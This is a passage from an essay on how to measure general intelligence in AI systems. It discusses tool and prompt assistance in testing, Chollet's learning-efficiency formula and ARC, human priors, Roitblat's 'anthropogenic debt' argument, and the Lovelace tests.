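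Kambhampati also concluded, based on GPT-4 and earlier models, that language models do not really reason or plan. GPT-4 solved about 30% of a set of block-stacking problems, and far fewer when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions. Those results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the warning about steering does not depend on them.

### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

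*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical trial that shows how hard it can be to say what a model did alone. The researchers recruited 50 American doctors in late 2023 and randomly chose half of them to use GPT-4. All 50 could use their normal reference sources and had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

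For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the likeliest and proposed next steps. Graders scored all of this without knowing who had used GPT-4. The researchers also ran GPT-4 without a doctor three times on the same cases:

| Group | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% |
| Doctors with usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% |
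| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

After statistical adjustment, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by an estimated two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so it may have made no difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, with a wide interval from 2 to 30.

Roitblat objects that GPT-4 did not really work alone, because the researchers had developed its prompt over several rounds, whereas the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes without training. He concludes that the groups differed in prompt quality and that the prompt writer supplied the extra intelligence.

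This is a fair objection to the word "alone", and Goh and colleagues suggest that the prompt may explain the gap. But their trial never tested why the doctors failed to match the model, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes. The doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. GPT-4 can help doctors with other tasks. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients.

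The kind of help the prompt gave also matters. The researchers used the same wording for every case, so the prompt could not contain any particular patient's diagnosis. It could still explain what a good answer should include, which is useful when graders award points for each part.

The prepared case summaries were probably a bigger help. Clinicians had already examined the patients, ordered the tests and summarised the results. The researchers removed some hints, for example by replacing "livedo reticularis", a term that points to certain diseases, with a plain description of a purple, red, lacy rash. The doctors in the trial got the same summaries, so the summaries gave GPT-4 no unfair advantage over them. But GPT-4 did not have to interview anyone or decide what to examine, and Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

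### Three rules and five hard cases

A tester needs a rule for what to allow. One option is to test nothing but the bare model. Another is to allow whatever human test-takers get, and a third is to allow whatever the system can obtain by its own choice. The rules give different answers in five hard cases:

| Possible help | Bare model only | Same as human test-takers | Whatever the system obtains by choice |
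|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator | No | If they have one | Yes |
| A library | No | If they have one | Yes |
| A program the system writes | It can write the program but not run it | If they can write and run programs | Yes |
| A copy of itself | No | Usually not, if they cannot confer | Yes |
| A hired expert | No | Not in an exam, perhaps in a job | Yes |

#### Nothing but the bare model

The strictest rule bars tools such as calculators and search engines, so they can't account for a model's success. Kelly and colleagues at Google used roughly this rule for their exam of easy questions.

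The rule can be rather arbitrary, though. A model that writes a program may also work through it line by line in its own output, so forbidding it to run the program mainly tests whether it can carry out many steps accurately. Similarly, a model can draft, criticise and rewrite its work within one long answer. It is hard to see why this should count as unaided if having the same model criticise the draft in a separate conversation does not.

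The rule may be impossible to apply. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and that the model may be hard to separate from the rest of the system. They also think that results from the model alone would not represent how people will use the system. They prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

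#### Whatever human test-takers get

Burnell and colleagues recommend that people and AI systems get the same instructions, response format and tools. The ARC Prize Foundation similarly tries to ensure that no test-taker has extra information or strategy in its puzzle tests. It also leaves tools such as web search and code execution off by default, declares any exceptions and scores a single run.

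Giving a machine and people the same tools is the natural rule for comparing them, but it doesn't make a test informative. A test of long division doesn't measure that skill if people and machines can use calculators. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which becomes a test of searching if the system can use the internet.

Access to the same resources can help a person and a model by different amounts. A library is a great help to a person who has read little of it, but a model may have trained on much of the same material and could draw on that training even in a closed-book exam.

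Copies of the system are harder still to classify, because people can't copy themselves. One copy that checks an answer is much like a candidate rereading their work, but a thousand copies that each work for an hour are more like a large company. A tester could limit the total cost or computing time instead of the number of copies.

#### Whatever the system can obtain by its own choice

One argument for the most permissive rule is that people solve most hard problems by finding the right tool, book or colleague. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) says that a benchmark for AGI should include knowing when to ask for help, since this requires a system to recognise the limits of its abilities.

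With enough money to pay experts, a system could pass almost any test by forwarding them the questions. Amazon Mechanical Turk works much like this. Customers use the website to pay people to do small tasks, so it can handle a great variety of problems. Morris and colleagues classify it as "General Non-AI".

#### Replacing the system with a forwarding program

A tester can often settle a hard case by imagining a trivial program in the system's place that only passes each problem to the helper and returns the reply. If the problem still gets solved, the helper could have done the work without the system.

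- With a calculator, the forwarding program can do a bare sum but not a word problem, because someone has to work out which sum to do.
- With a library that has a good search function, it can answer "In what year did this treaty end?" but probably not a question that requires comparing several accounts.
- With a program that the system would have written, it gets nowhere, since there is no program. The credit belongs to the system.
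- With a copy of the system, it succeeds, but the copy is the same system, so the solution did not come from outside.
- With a hired expert, it does as well as the expert, so a pass is evidence only that the system can find and hire one.

Hiring experts well is a skill, but testing it would require experts who are sometimes wrong, so that the system has to judge their answers. A stronger AI model should also count as an expert, since it isn't a copy of the system being tested.

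For a test meant to recognise AGI, a reasonable compromise is to let the system use anything it can find except a helper that could have solved the problem on its own. People in the comparison group should have the same options. Morris and colleagues give a good reason to let people use modern tools. Comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids is a more informative way to judge whether the car is safe enough than comparing it with a driver who has none.

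### When a poor set-up understates ability

A tester who worries only about giving too much help can easily give too little. If a model fails because nobody explained the answer format, or because it had no way to read a chart, the failure is weak evidence that it can't solve the problem.

In the 2025 Turing test by Jones and Bergen, for example, GPT-4.5 succeeded 73% of the time when instructed to play a character but only 36% of the time without those instructions. If the pass mark was 50%, a tester who tried only the plain prompt would have concluded that the model could not pass. The instructions supplied a strategy, so the success was not unaided. But they contained none of the replies, and GPT-4.5 had to stay in character by itself through five minutes of questions it had not seen before, so the plain prompt understated how well it could imitate a person.

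Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator from OpenAI, as "Expert" because its pictures were better than most people can draw. But they thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write good enough prompts. Skilled prompt writers sold their prompts online.

A tester can reduce both errors by writing one general prompt before seeing the test problems and using it for all of them. The prompt should explain the task, the tools and the scoring as fully as the instructions for human test-takers do. If people refine the prompt on the test problems, they may gradually put parts of the solutions into it. It also helps to run the test twice, with and without the optional tools, and publish both scores. If a model scores 40% without a calculator and 90% with one, for example, arithmetic was probably its main weakness.

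### Capability and autonomy

A system that works under close supervision does not necessarily need the supervision. Morris and colleagues therefore rate capability and autonomy separately. Capability has two dimensions. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and performance is how well it does them compared with skilled adults:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
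| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A narrow system can rank high on performance. Morris and colleagues call Watson a Competent narrow AI and Deep Blue an Exceptional one. In 2023 they classed ChatGPT and similar systems as Emerging AGI because they were good at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not yet at most tasks.

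Autonomy has its own scale, based on how people and the system share the work. At level 0, a person does everything. The AI is a tool at level 1, a consultant at level 2, a collaborator at level 3, an expert that leads the work at level 4, and a fully autonomous agent at level 5. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people may choose a lower one for safety, education or enjoyment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also interprets autonomy in this scheme as a separate dimension, not a condition for reaching a capability level.

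Some definitions of AGI include autonomy. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates autonomy and generality separately, but it defines autonomy as a capacity to act without outside direction or control. By this definition, a system could be highly autonomous even while its owner approves every step.

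Supervision does not always count as outside help. Suppose an AI agent repairs software and a person has to approve each command. If the person blocks only commands that could damage other systems, the agent still has to find the repair itself. But if the person also blocks harmless commands that look like mistakes, the agent can learn from each refusal that it is on the wrong track, much as the horse Clever Hans learned when to stop tapping from a movement of the questioner's head. A tester who needs a supervisor for safety should choose one who does not know the solution, and write down beforehand what the supervisor may block.

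## Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Rules about calculators or hints cannot limit the help a machine receives before the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the main attempt to put this help into a formula. He argues that developers can give a machine almost any level of skill even if it has hardly any intelligence.

They can do this in two ways. The first is to add priors, which are the knowledge and assumptions a system has before it starts a task. A programmer can study a type of IQ question, work out how to solve it and write that method into a program, as someone did in the 1960s for geometric analogies. In Chollet's view, the programmer has solved the problems, and the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

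The second way is to add experience, meaning data and practice. Chollet imagines a table that pairs game situations with good moves. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and makes the move stored with it. With enough entries it could master any video game, but it would still handle only situations close to stored ones. Chollet's table is much like Block's lookup table, except that it allows near matches and gets its entries from data.

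OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of practice. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

### Degrees of generalization

Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes four degrees:

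- **None.** Nothing about the task is uncertain. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible continuation does not need to generalize.
- **Local.** The system handles new cases of a familiar kind. After training on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs, it can sort photographs it has not seen.
- **Broad.** The system handles a whole category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee. Chollet's examples include the coffee test.
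- **Extreme.** The system handles entirely new tasks, across many domains, that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met. In 2019, humans and possibly some other animals were the only examples.

Chollet doubted at the time that any AI system had reached even the broad degree. Robots that tidy kitchens in unfamiliar houses now come close to it, at least for that task.

Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalization across the tasks humans can do, and rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he argues that human minds are specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

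### What the developers have seen

A system may handle a situation that is new to it only because its developers anticipated the situation. Chollet therefore distinguishes system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations the system has not met, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met.

In CoinRun, a video game whose levels come from a computer program, researchers train an AI player on some levels and test it on others. If it does well, it has shown system-centric generalization, because it has never played the test levels. But it has shown little or no developer-aware generalization, because developers have the program that makes the levels, so they know what the levels can contain and can produce as many practice levels as they like.

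Chollet suggests that an independent tester should invent related games with new rules, keep them secret from the developers, and measure how much practice the system needs to learn each one. A system that plays Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends, a game of the same type. A weaker version of the test would add new characters, which a strong human player can often use well on the first try.

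It is not enough for a puzzle to be new to a language model's developers, because contamination of the training data can still make it familiar to the model.

### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", accounting for priors, experience and how much generalization the tasks require. His formula separates a learning system from the "skill program" it produces. For example, the system might be a method for training networks to play games, and the skill program the network it trains for one game.

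During training, the system produces a skill program, the program responds to a situation, and the system uses the feedback to improve. The final skill program then faces new situations without any further learning. Its average score is its skill. The intelligence of the system is

I = Avg [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

where the average runs over all the tasks in the scope, and the sum runs over every course of training that brings the system to the required skill.

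| Term | Meaning | Can a tester find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The tasks that matter and that the system can learn | The tester chooses which tasks matter |
| ω, task value | How much it matters to do this task well | The tester chooses it |
| θ, skill threshold | The skill at which the task counts as solved | The tester chooses it, and can check whether a system reaches it |
| C, curriculum | The situations, responses and feedback during training | Yes, with full records |
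| p(C) | The probability of that curriculum | Only roughly, by repeating the training |
| GD, generalization difficulty | How much of the solution is still missing, given the initial system and the simplest program that fits the training cases | No |
| P, priors | The share of the solution that the initial system already contains | No |
| E, experience | The relevant new information received in training, relative to the length of the solution | No |

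"The solution" here means the shortest program that reaches the skill threshold on new cases. The last three terms depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so they are uncomputable, like Legg and Hutter's measure.

Generalization difficulty is high when the simplest rule that fits the training cases needs a lot of rewriting to fit later ones. Suppose a system has to label numbers as true or false, and its training cases are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. One of the simplest rules that fits both is "positive numbers are true". This rule fails if the next case is −0.1 and the right label is true. A longer program that stores both training cases and copies the label of the nearer one would succeed, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

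Chollet concludes that a learner should not just keep the simplest rule that fits. His example shows only that the simplest rule can fail, since the longer program would have been wrong if the label of −0.1 had been false.

Experience includes only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system. If two systems are given the same 100 lessons and one learns everything useful from the first ten, only those ten count as its experience. All 100 count for the other, slower system, which needs the repetition.

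### A simplified example

Suppose systems A and B reach the same skill on a task whose solution contains 10 units of information. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the task value and the threshold are both 1, that each system has only one curriculum, with probability 1, and that the difficulty is 0.5 for both.

Both systems start with 4 units of relevant knowledge. A learns the rest from 6 units of experience, for a total of 10. B needs the same information again and again and uses 96 units, for a total of 100. Dividing by the length of the solution gives 1 for A and 10 for B, so

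- A scores 0.5 / 1 = 0.5
- B scores 0.5 / 10 = 0.05

On this task, A is ten times as intelligent as B, although both end up equally skilled. The units are invented, and nobody could measure them this precisely in a real system.

Suppose the makers of a third system, C, built in all 10 units. C's priors and experience come to 1, the same as A's. But C already has the whole solution, so its generalization difficulty is zero, and so is its score. This seems right for a program like Deep Blue, but a system that could already do everything in the human range would also score zero on all of it.

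The choice of skill threshold can reverse a ranking of how efficiently systems learn. For example, one system might win 60% of its games after 10 practice games and 90% after 1,000, while another wins 60% after 50 and 90% after 200. The first needs a fifth as much practice as the second to reach 60%, but five times as much to reach 90%. Chollet therefore insists that testers compare systems at a fixed level of skill, but they still have to choose that level.

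### How much the mathematics adds

Gurevich (2024) objects in *On a measure of intelligence* that the formula, like Legg and Hutter's, depends heavily on the programming language. Generalization difficulty is one program length divided by another, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the lengths are 1 and 100 in one language, so that the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million to both lengths, the same task's difficulty is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1.

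A million is an extreme figure, and Gurevich accepts that a tester could fix one language with as little built-in information as possible. But he adds that any computable estimate of the true shortest length will be off by an arbitrarily large amount for some programs. He also points out that Chollet proves no theorems with the formula, and thinks Chollet's approach does not really rest on the mathematics.

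The formula seems most useful as a list of what a tester must measure or hold constant. Chollet claims little more for it, offering it as a practical guide rather than the one true definition.

### A version that a computer can calculate

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues replaced the terms that nobody can compute with computable ones. To get a score on their "g-index", a system reads a request in English, such as one to search Google and save the results in a file. It then writes a program made of standard components joined by wires.

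The scoring software searches for the largest arrangement of components that this program and a reference solution have in common. It uses this to calculate a distance between 0, for identical programs, and 1, for programs with nothing in common. Generalization difficulty depends on the same kind of distance, measured from the reference solution to the nearest solution in the training data. Experience is the logarithm of the computing used in training, and priors are a constant.

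The researchers tried this on four language models, which they trained further on 16 kinds of task. Two of the results were:

| Model | Training examples | Performance | g-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | 2,560 | 0.697 | 7,903 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 5,120 | 0.708 | 6,390 |

The larger model did slightly better on the tasks but used 46 times as much computing and twice as many examples, so its g-index was lower. The g-index can therefore rank a less skilled system above a more skilled one that used more computing and examples in training, which is one thing Chollet wanted.

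The numbers mean little. Because of the logarithm, 46 times the computing raises the experience term by only about a third, and the researchers chose the other constants to suit trends in their experiments. Computing also differs from experience in Chollet's sense, which depends on the information received. A student who thinks about a page for an hour has received no more information than one who thinks about it for a minute. Correct programs also score lower if they work differently from the reference solution. The average distance between the test tasks and the training tasks was only 0.09, so the experiment tested local generalization.

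The treatment of priors is the most serious problem. All four models had learned from large amounts of text before the experiment began, and the constant treats this learning as negligible, although it is exactly the kind of earlier help that Chollet wanted to count. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to measure it.

### Chollet's requirements for a fair benchmark

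Chollet's own solution is to hold constant what nobody can calculate. If two systems have similar priors and must reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that needs less experience is more intelligent. (*ARC-AGI-3* simplifies this further, by counting how many actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game.) A benchmark that is fair to humans and machines should meet these requirements:

- Its makers say what a good score should predict, and check this against success at real tasks.
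- Other researchers who repeat the test get the same result.
- Neither the system nor its developers know the test tasks in advance.
- Its makers say whether it tests local, broad or extreme generalization, and preferably measure the difficulty.
- Nobody can generate unlimited practice data for it.
- Its makers list every prior that it assumes.
- It requires only priors that humans have, and no more practice than a human could do.

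For the list of priors, Chollet turned to "core knowledge", a theory in developmental psychology about what people are born with or develop very early. He allows four kinds:

- **Objects.** Things hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect each other by contact.
- **Agents.** Some things have goals. If one shape keeps following another, people assume that it is chasing it.
- **Numbers.** People can compare, add and subtract small quantities.
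- **Geometry.** People understand distance, direction, and inside and outside.

A test based on these priors cannot use language, arrows, pictures of cats or games like chess, because people have to learn about them. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new case. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles secret.

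Chollet admitted that ARC did not meet all of his requirements. He had not measured the difficulty of the puzzles or shown that scores predicted anything else, and he was unsure that he had captured core knowledge correctly. The theory of core knowledge is also unsettled, and Gurevich quotes two of its leading proponents as suggesting a possible fifth kind of core knowledge, about social partners.

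Chollet also wrote most of the puzzles by hand to make practice data hard to produce. Others have since built *ARC-GEN* (2025), a program that generates imitations of them. More examples of a known puzzle do not reveal the rule of a secret one, but they make it easier to train a system to solve puzzles of this general type.

### Counting what evolution supplied

A common objection is that humans have had a head start no one can measure. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) describes the argument that evolution was, in effect, a very long period of training before birth. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues ask whether human priors should count as infinite.

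Priors cannot grow without limit in Chollet's formula, because they are measured as a share of the solution and never exceed 1. The size of the genome also limits the priors that humans can inherit. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, according to *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021). Each position holds one of four chemical bases and carries at most two bits, so the whole genome holds at most about 750 megabytes.

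*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that the brain's wiring appears at least a million times more complex than the genome could specify, so genes can supply only general rules for building a brain. Chollet adds that evolution can record only facts that affect survival and stay true for a very long time, which excludes facts about chess and tax law.

However, a small amount of information can have a large effect. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) argues that the genome still has plenty of room for innate priors. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports that simulated evolution made artificial neural networks learn about ten times as fast, although its effect did not show in their performance before training. If human priors are like this, even very thorough tests of newborn babies could miss them. The objection therefore rules out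 a precise figure for human priors, although the figure has an upper limit.

Adults also bring a lifetime of learning to a test. An online essay, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues with a simple video game. People normally finished it in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and keys so that players couldn't recognise them, people took more than 20 minutes. Similar disguises in a smaller game had little effect on a learning program, because it had no prior knowledge of such objects.

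The essay makes a similar point about driving. A teenager learns in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of learning about the world. In the comments, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare those hours with a self-driving car's training data. But he argued that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author was less sure, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving.

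### Knowledge inside a pretrained model

The same problem arises with a modern language model, and it is harder to solve. The model's priors include everything relevant to the task that it learned beforehand. The relevant knowledge for a history question presumably comes from history books, but almost anything the model learned could be relevant to a new puzzle game. For example, it may have learned from a crime novel that keys open doors.

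Chollet's rule is fair in principle but hard to apply. A system should not be penalized for knowledge that is irrelevant to the task, such as Latin when the task is to stack boxes, but nobody can identify which of a system's billions of parameters are relevant to a given task.

A tester can instead measure the effect of a prior by comparing a system's scores with and without it, as Venkatasubramanian and colleagues suggest. This is practical for a single built-in rule, but removing a large model's knowledge of one subject would usually mean retraining the model.

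Another way is to start with a world small enough to control. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) describes tasks built from combinations of rules, some of which the researchers hold back during training. The difficulty depends on how many and which rules they hold back, so they can measure generalization directly. But even the hardest level is only a small step towards broad generalization. When a commercial model's training data is secret, testers can at best choose tasks for which relevant knowledge is likely to be scarce.

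### Whether efficiency matters

Some researchers judge general intelligence by what a system can achieve, regardless of how much it had to read to get there. A patient who needs a cure, for example, will not care whether the system that found it read a million times as much as a doctor. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that Belkin, Danks and two colleagues use three levels of increasingly demanding achievements, from adequate conversation to olympiad gold medals and revolutionary discoveries. They regard many features of human thought as inessential, and they think leading language models already meet the first two levels.

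*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examined a similar claim, that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many mental tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition based on performance but not under one based on learning efficiency. Better evidence about the systems would not settle a disagreement over which definition to use, because the two measure different things.

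Slow learning is also less of a handicap for computers, because thousands of copies of a system can practise at the same time and share what they learn. Chollet recognises that information is not the only possible measure, and suggests that some testers may want to measure computing, time, energy or risk. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes dividing what a system has learned by the sum of its data, energy, development and time costs, but adding these would first require deciding how many hours are equivalent to a kilowatt-hour. The choice of measure matters a great deal in practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

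When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon it captures. One good answer is the ability to cope when there is little chance to practice. Learning efficiently is then part of being competent. If a new disease has affected only 20 people, or a damaged spacecraft has a fault no one has seen before, a system that needs thousands of examples will fail, however many copies of it there are.

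Chollet's measure covers only learning, but an AGI can also use skills it already has. A system with a low score might still be an AGI if it had already learned nearly everything people can do, and a very efficient learner that hadn't yet been taught anything might not be one.

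## Where learning ends and help begins

Chollet's formula counts everything a system knew or learned before a test against it. The idea behind the formula leads to a puzzle when someone applies it to people:

1. What others supplied is not a system's own achievement.
2. Teachers, books and the surrounding culture supplied nearly everything that an educated person can do.
3. So either people are not generally intelligent, or being taught does not count as help.

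The claim about educated people is hard to deny. Someone who divides 3,216 by 12 on paper uses numerals and a method that other people took thousands of years to develop. Lupyan told Scientific American that today's pupils can learn calculus because humans have built up more knowledge and now put less effort into teaching how to get food and more into teaching computation. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) went further in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, writing that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

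### Ways out of the puzzle

One response is to accept that humans are not generally intelligent. This is consistent, but people usually define AGI by the range of problems that humans can solve, so a standard that excludes humans is useless for recognising AGI.

Another possible rule, that nothing supplied before the test counts as help, is far too permissive. Under it, Block's lookup table would count as unaided, even though its programmers supply every reply before the conversation starts.

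One could also credit humanity as a whole with working out calculus unaided, since no outsider taught it to humans. But this counts the species as generally intelligent and leaves open whether any one person is, and a tester normally has to judge a single system.

The puzzle comes from confusing credit with ability. People with good eyesight did nothing to earn it, but they still see well. A pupil who learned calculus from an excellent teacher may deserve less credit than one who struggled through a bad textbook, but may be just as good at it. Whether a system is an AGI depends on what it can do, so where its abilities came from doesn't matter in itself.

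The source of an ability still matters as evidence of how a system will do on new problems. A system that was given answers will probably fail on problems whose answers nobody supplied, while a learner that turned a lesson into a skill will probably solve many problems the teacher never mentioned. The tester has to find out which of these happened, and many cases fall in between, such as when a teacher drills a class on one type of exam question.

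### Anthropogenic debt

Roitblat applies the idea that supplied work is not the system's own to machines. To show the size of a language model's "anthropogenic debt" to people, he lists 17 things that they contribute when it solves a problem. He lists only one contribution by the machine, which is adjusting its parameters during training. The 17 human contributions fall into four groups, and each group has a rough counterpart in a person's life:

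| What people supply to a model | Human counterpart |
|---|---|
| Number and types of layers, connections between them, how units respond to input, number of attention heads (parts that relate words to each other), amount of text it can handle at once | Genes that guide the growth of the brain |
| How words become numbers, method of adjusting parameters, rules for using human feedback, training schedule for each layer | The way brains encode sounds and change with experience |
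| Training data, training task, measures of progress, human feedback | Books, syllabus, exams and teachers' corrections |
| Choice of problem, prompt, settings such as how random the output is | An exam question or an employer's instructions |

Roitblat compares the model to a marathon runner who drives to within a few feet of the finish and walks across the line. By that comparison, a calculus student hasn't done much of the work either, because Newton, Leibniz and three centuries of teachers did most of it.

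Counting the entries is also misleading, because the single entry "adjusting parameters" covers everything the network learns, from spelling to finding faults in software. A similar list for a child could have only one entry in the child's column, "changing the connections between brain cells."

The human contributions also differ greatly in how much of a solution they contain. A prompt can contain nearly the whole answer, but the number of layers in a model contains little of any answer, since it is the same when the model writes a sonnet as when it checks a contract. The important difference is how closely people aimed a contribution at the problems in the test. Evolution did not shape the human brain for any exam, whereas developers can adjust a model's training based on its benchmark scores.

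People no longer make all of these contributions, because models can now write practice problems, grade other models' answers and program experiments. If a model prepares its successor's training, the successor relies less on people but receives just as much outside help, since help from other systems counts too. Outside help decreases only when a system does the work for itself. A system that chose its own exercises and improved by doing them would have earned its skill much as a person does by practising the piano.

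Roitblat's better argument is that people set up the problems computers solve. He quotes a formula by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which learning consists of representation, evaluation and optimization, and says that people provide everything except the optimization. Computers could not play expert chess until someone thought of representing the game as a tree of moves and countermoves. Similarly, anyone who passed school algebra can use E = mc², but Einstein had to rethink what mass and energy are to write it.

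One of Roitblat's examples is a puzzle about a checkerboard, which has 32 red and 32 black squares. Each domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 32 dominoes can cover the whole board. Suppose someone cuts off two diagonally opposite corners, both red. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A solver could try one arrangement after another without ever seeming to get closer to an answer. The insight is that every domino covers one red square and one black one. Since the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, no arrangement will work. The same argument applies immediately to larger boards.

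Roitblat concludes that a model will not be generally intelligent until it creates its own representations and ways of evaluating solutions. Nearly everyone would fail this standard if it required ideas as original as Einstein's. Most people who know the checkerboard argument learned it from somebody else. But Roitblat points out that ordinary people deal with small, badly defined problems every day. A family deciding how to care for an elderly relative, for instance, must first work out what the problem is.

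The important distinction seems to be between help people give once and help they must repeat for each new problem. Designing a network and teaching it language are help of the first kind, like an upbringing that serves a person for a lifetime of problems. If an expert must turn every messy situation into a neat question before the system can start, the system lacks an ability that people have. A tester can check for this by giving the system the messy situation itself.

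### The Lovelace Test

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues tried to settle whose work an output is by looking at what the designers understand. Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer in 1843, remarked that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, argued that the Turing test encourages programmers to use tricks, and named their alternative after her. (Ferrucci later led the team that built Watson.) A system passes if

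- it produces some output;
- it does so by a process that it can repeat, and not through a hardware fault;
- its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

The idea is appealing because if designers can't explain an output, they presumably didn't put it there. Every pun Block's machine makes would fail, since a programmer could point to the entry and say who wrote it.

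Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) stresses that a surprising result is not necessarily creative. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but with enough time they could have traced how it chose each one.

In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, Riedl (2014) reports the objection that no machine can pass, because anyone with the resources to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. Even if the system learns, its designer could work out what data must have led to the result.

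A looser idea of explanation makes the test too easy. The developers of a large neural network can describe how they trained it, but they usually can't say which of its billions of parameters led to a particular sentence, or why. If that counts as failing to explain, a narrow network that only labels photographs may pass too. The verdict therefore depends mostly on how detailed an explanation has to be. A better method of analysing networks could also turn a pass into a failure, even if the system hasn't changed.

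The test gives strange results when applied to people. A good teacher can often explain exactly how a pupil reached an answer, but the pupil has still solved the problem.

#### Tests that leave out the designer

Riedl proposed a replacement, the Lovelace 2.0 Test, in which a judge names a type of work and a set of conditions. One of his examples is a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy, and the girl and a talking cat save the world. The system passes if the judge agrees that its work meets the conditions. The work need not be beautiful, or better than an unskilled person could manage. A referee can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average human.

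To compare systems, each judge adds one condition at a time until the system fails. Riedl's score is the average, across judges, of the number of the round in which that happens. If a system fails three judges in rounds 4, 6 and 8, it scores 6. (Riedl calls this the average number of challenges passed, which would actually be 5.)

Letting the judge choose the conditions freely makes it hard to prepare stored answers, for the same reason that free questioning does in the Turing test. Riedl, however, made the test passable by dropping the question about the designer. A good score is evidence that the system can follow unusual instructions, but the judge learns nothing about what people taught it.

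Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, moved further from the original by asking 46 master's students in cognitive science or computer science to distinguish AI images from human art. Under some conditions, they did no better than chance. To ensure the images were good, Gajewska used DALL-E 2 images that OpenAI had posted, so people had already selected them.

That kind of selection can decide the result. Gajewska describes a 2021 experiment by Köbis and Mossink with poems by the early language model GPT-2. Readers could not reliably tell them from human poems when a person had picked the best of several, but they could when the poems were picked at random, so the person's judgment accounted for part of the success.

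### Skills that someone bolted on

Stuart Armstrong and his readers argued about a similar question in 2013, in the comments on his post *General intelligence test*. Armstrong suggested that an AI designed for language controlling a robot arm well enough to catch balls would be huge evidence of general intelligence. A reader replied that catching a ball is simple for a computer once it has a model of the scene, and that someone could add a narrow ball-catching program to any AI that could hold a conversation.

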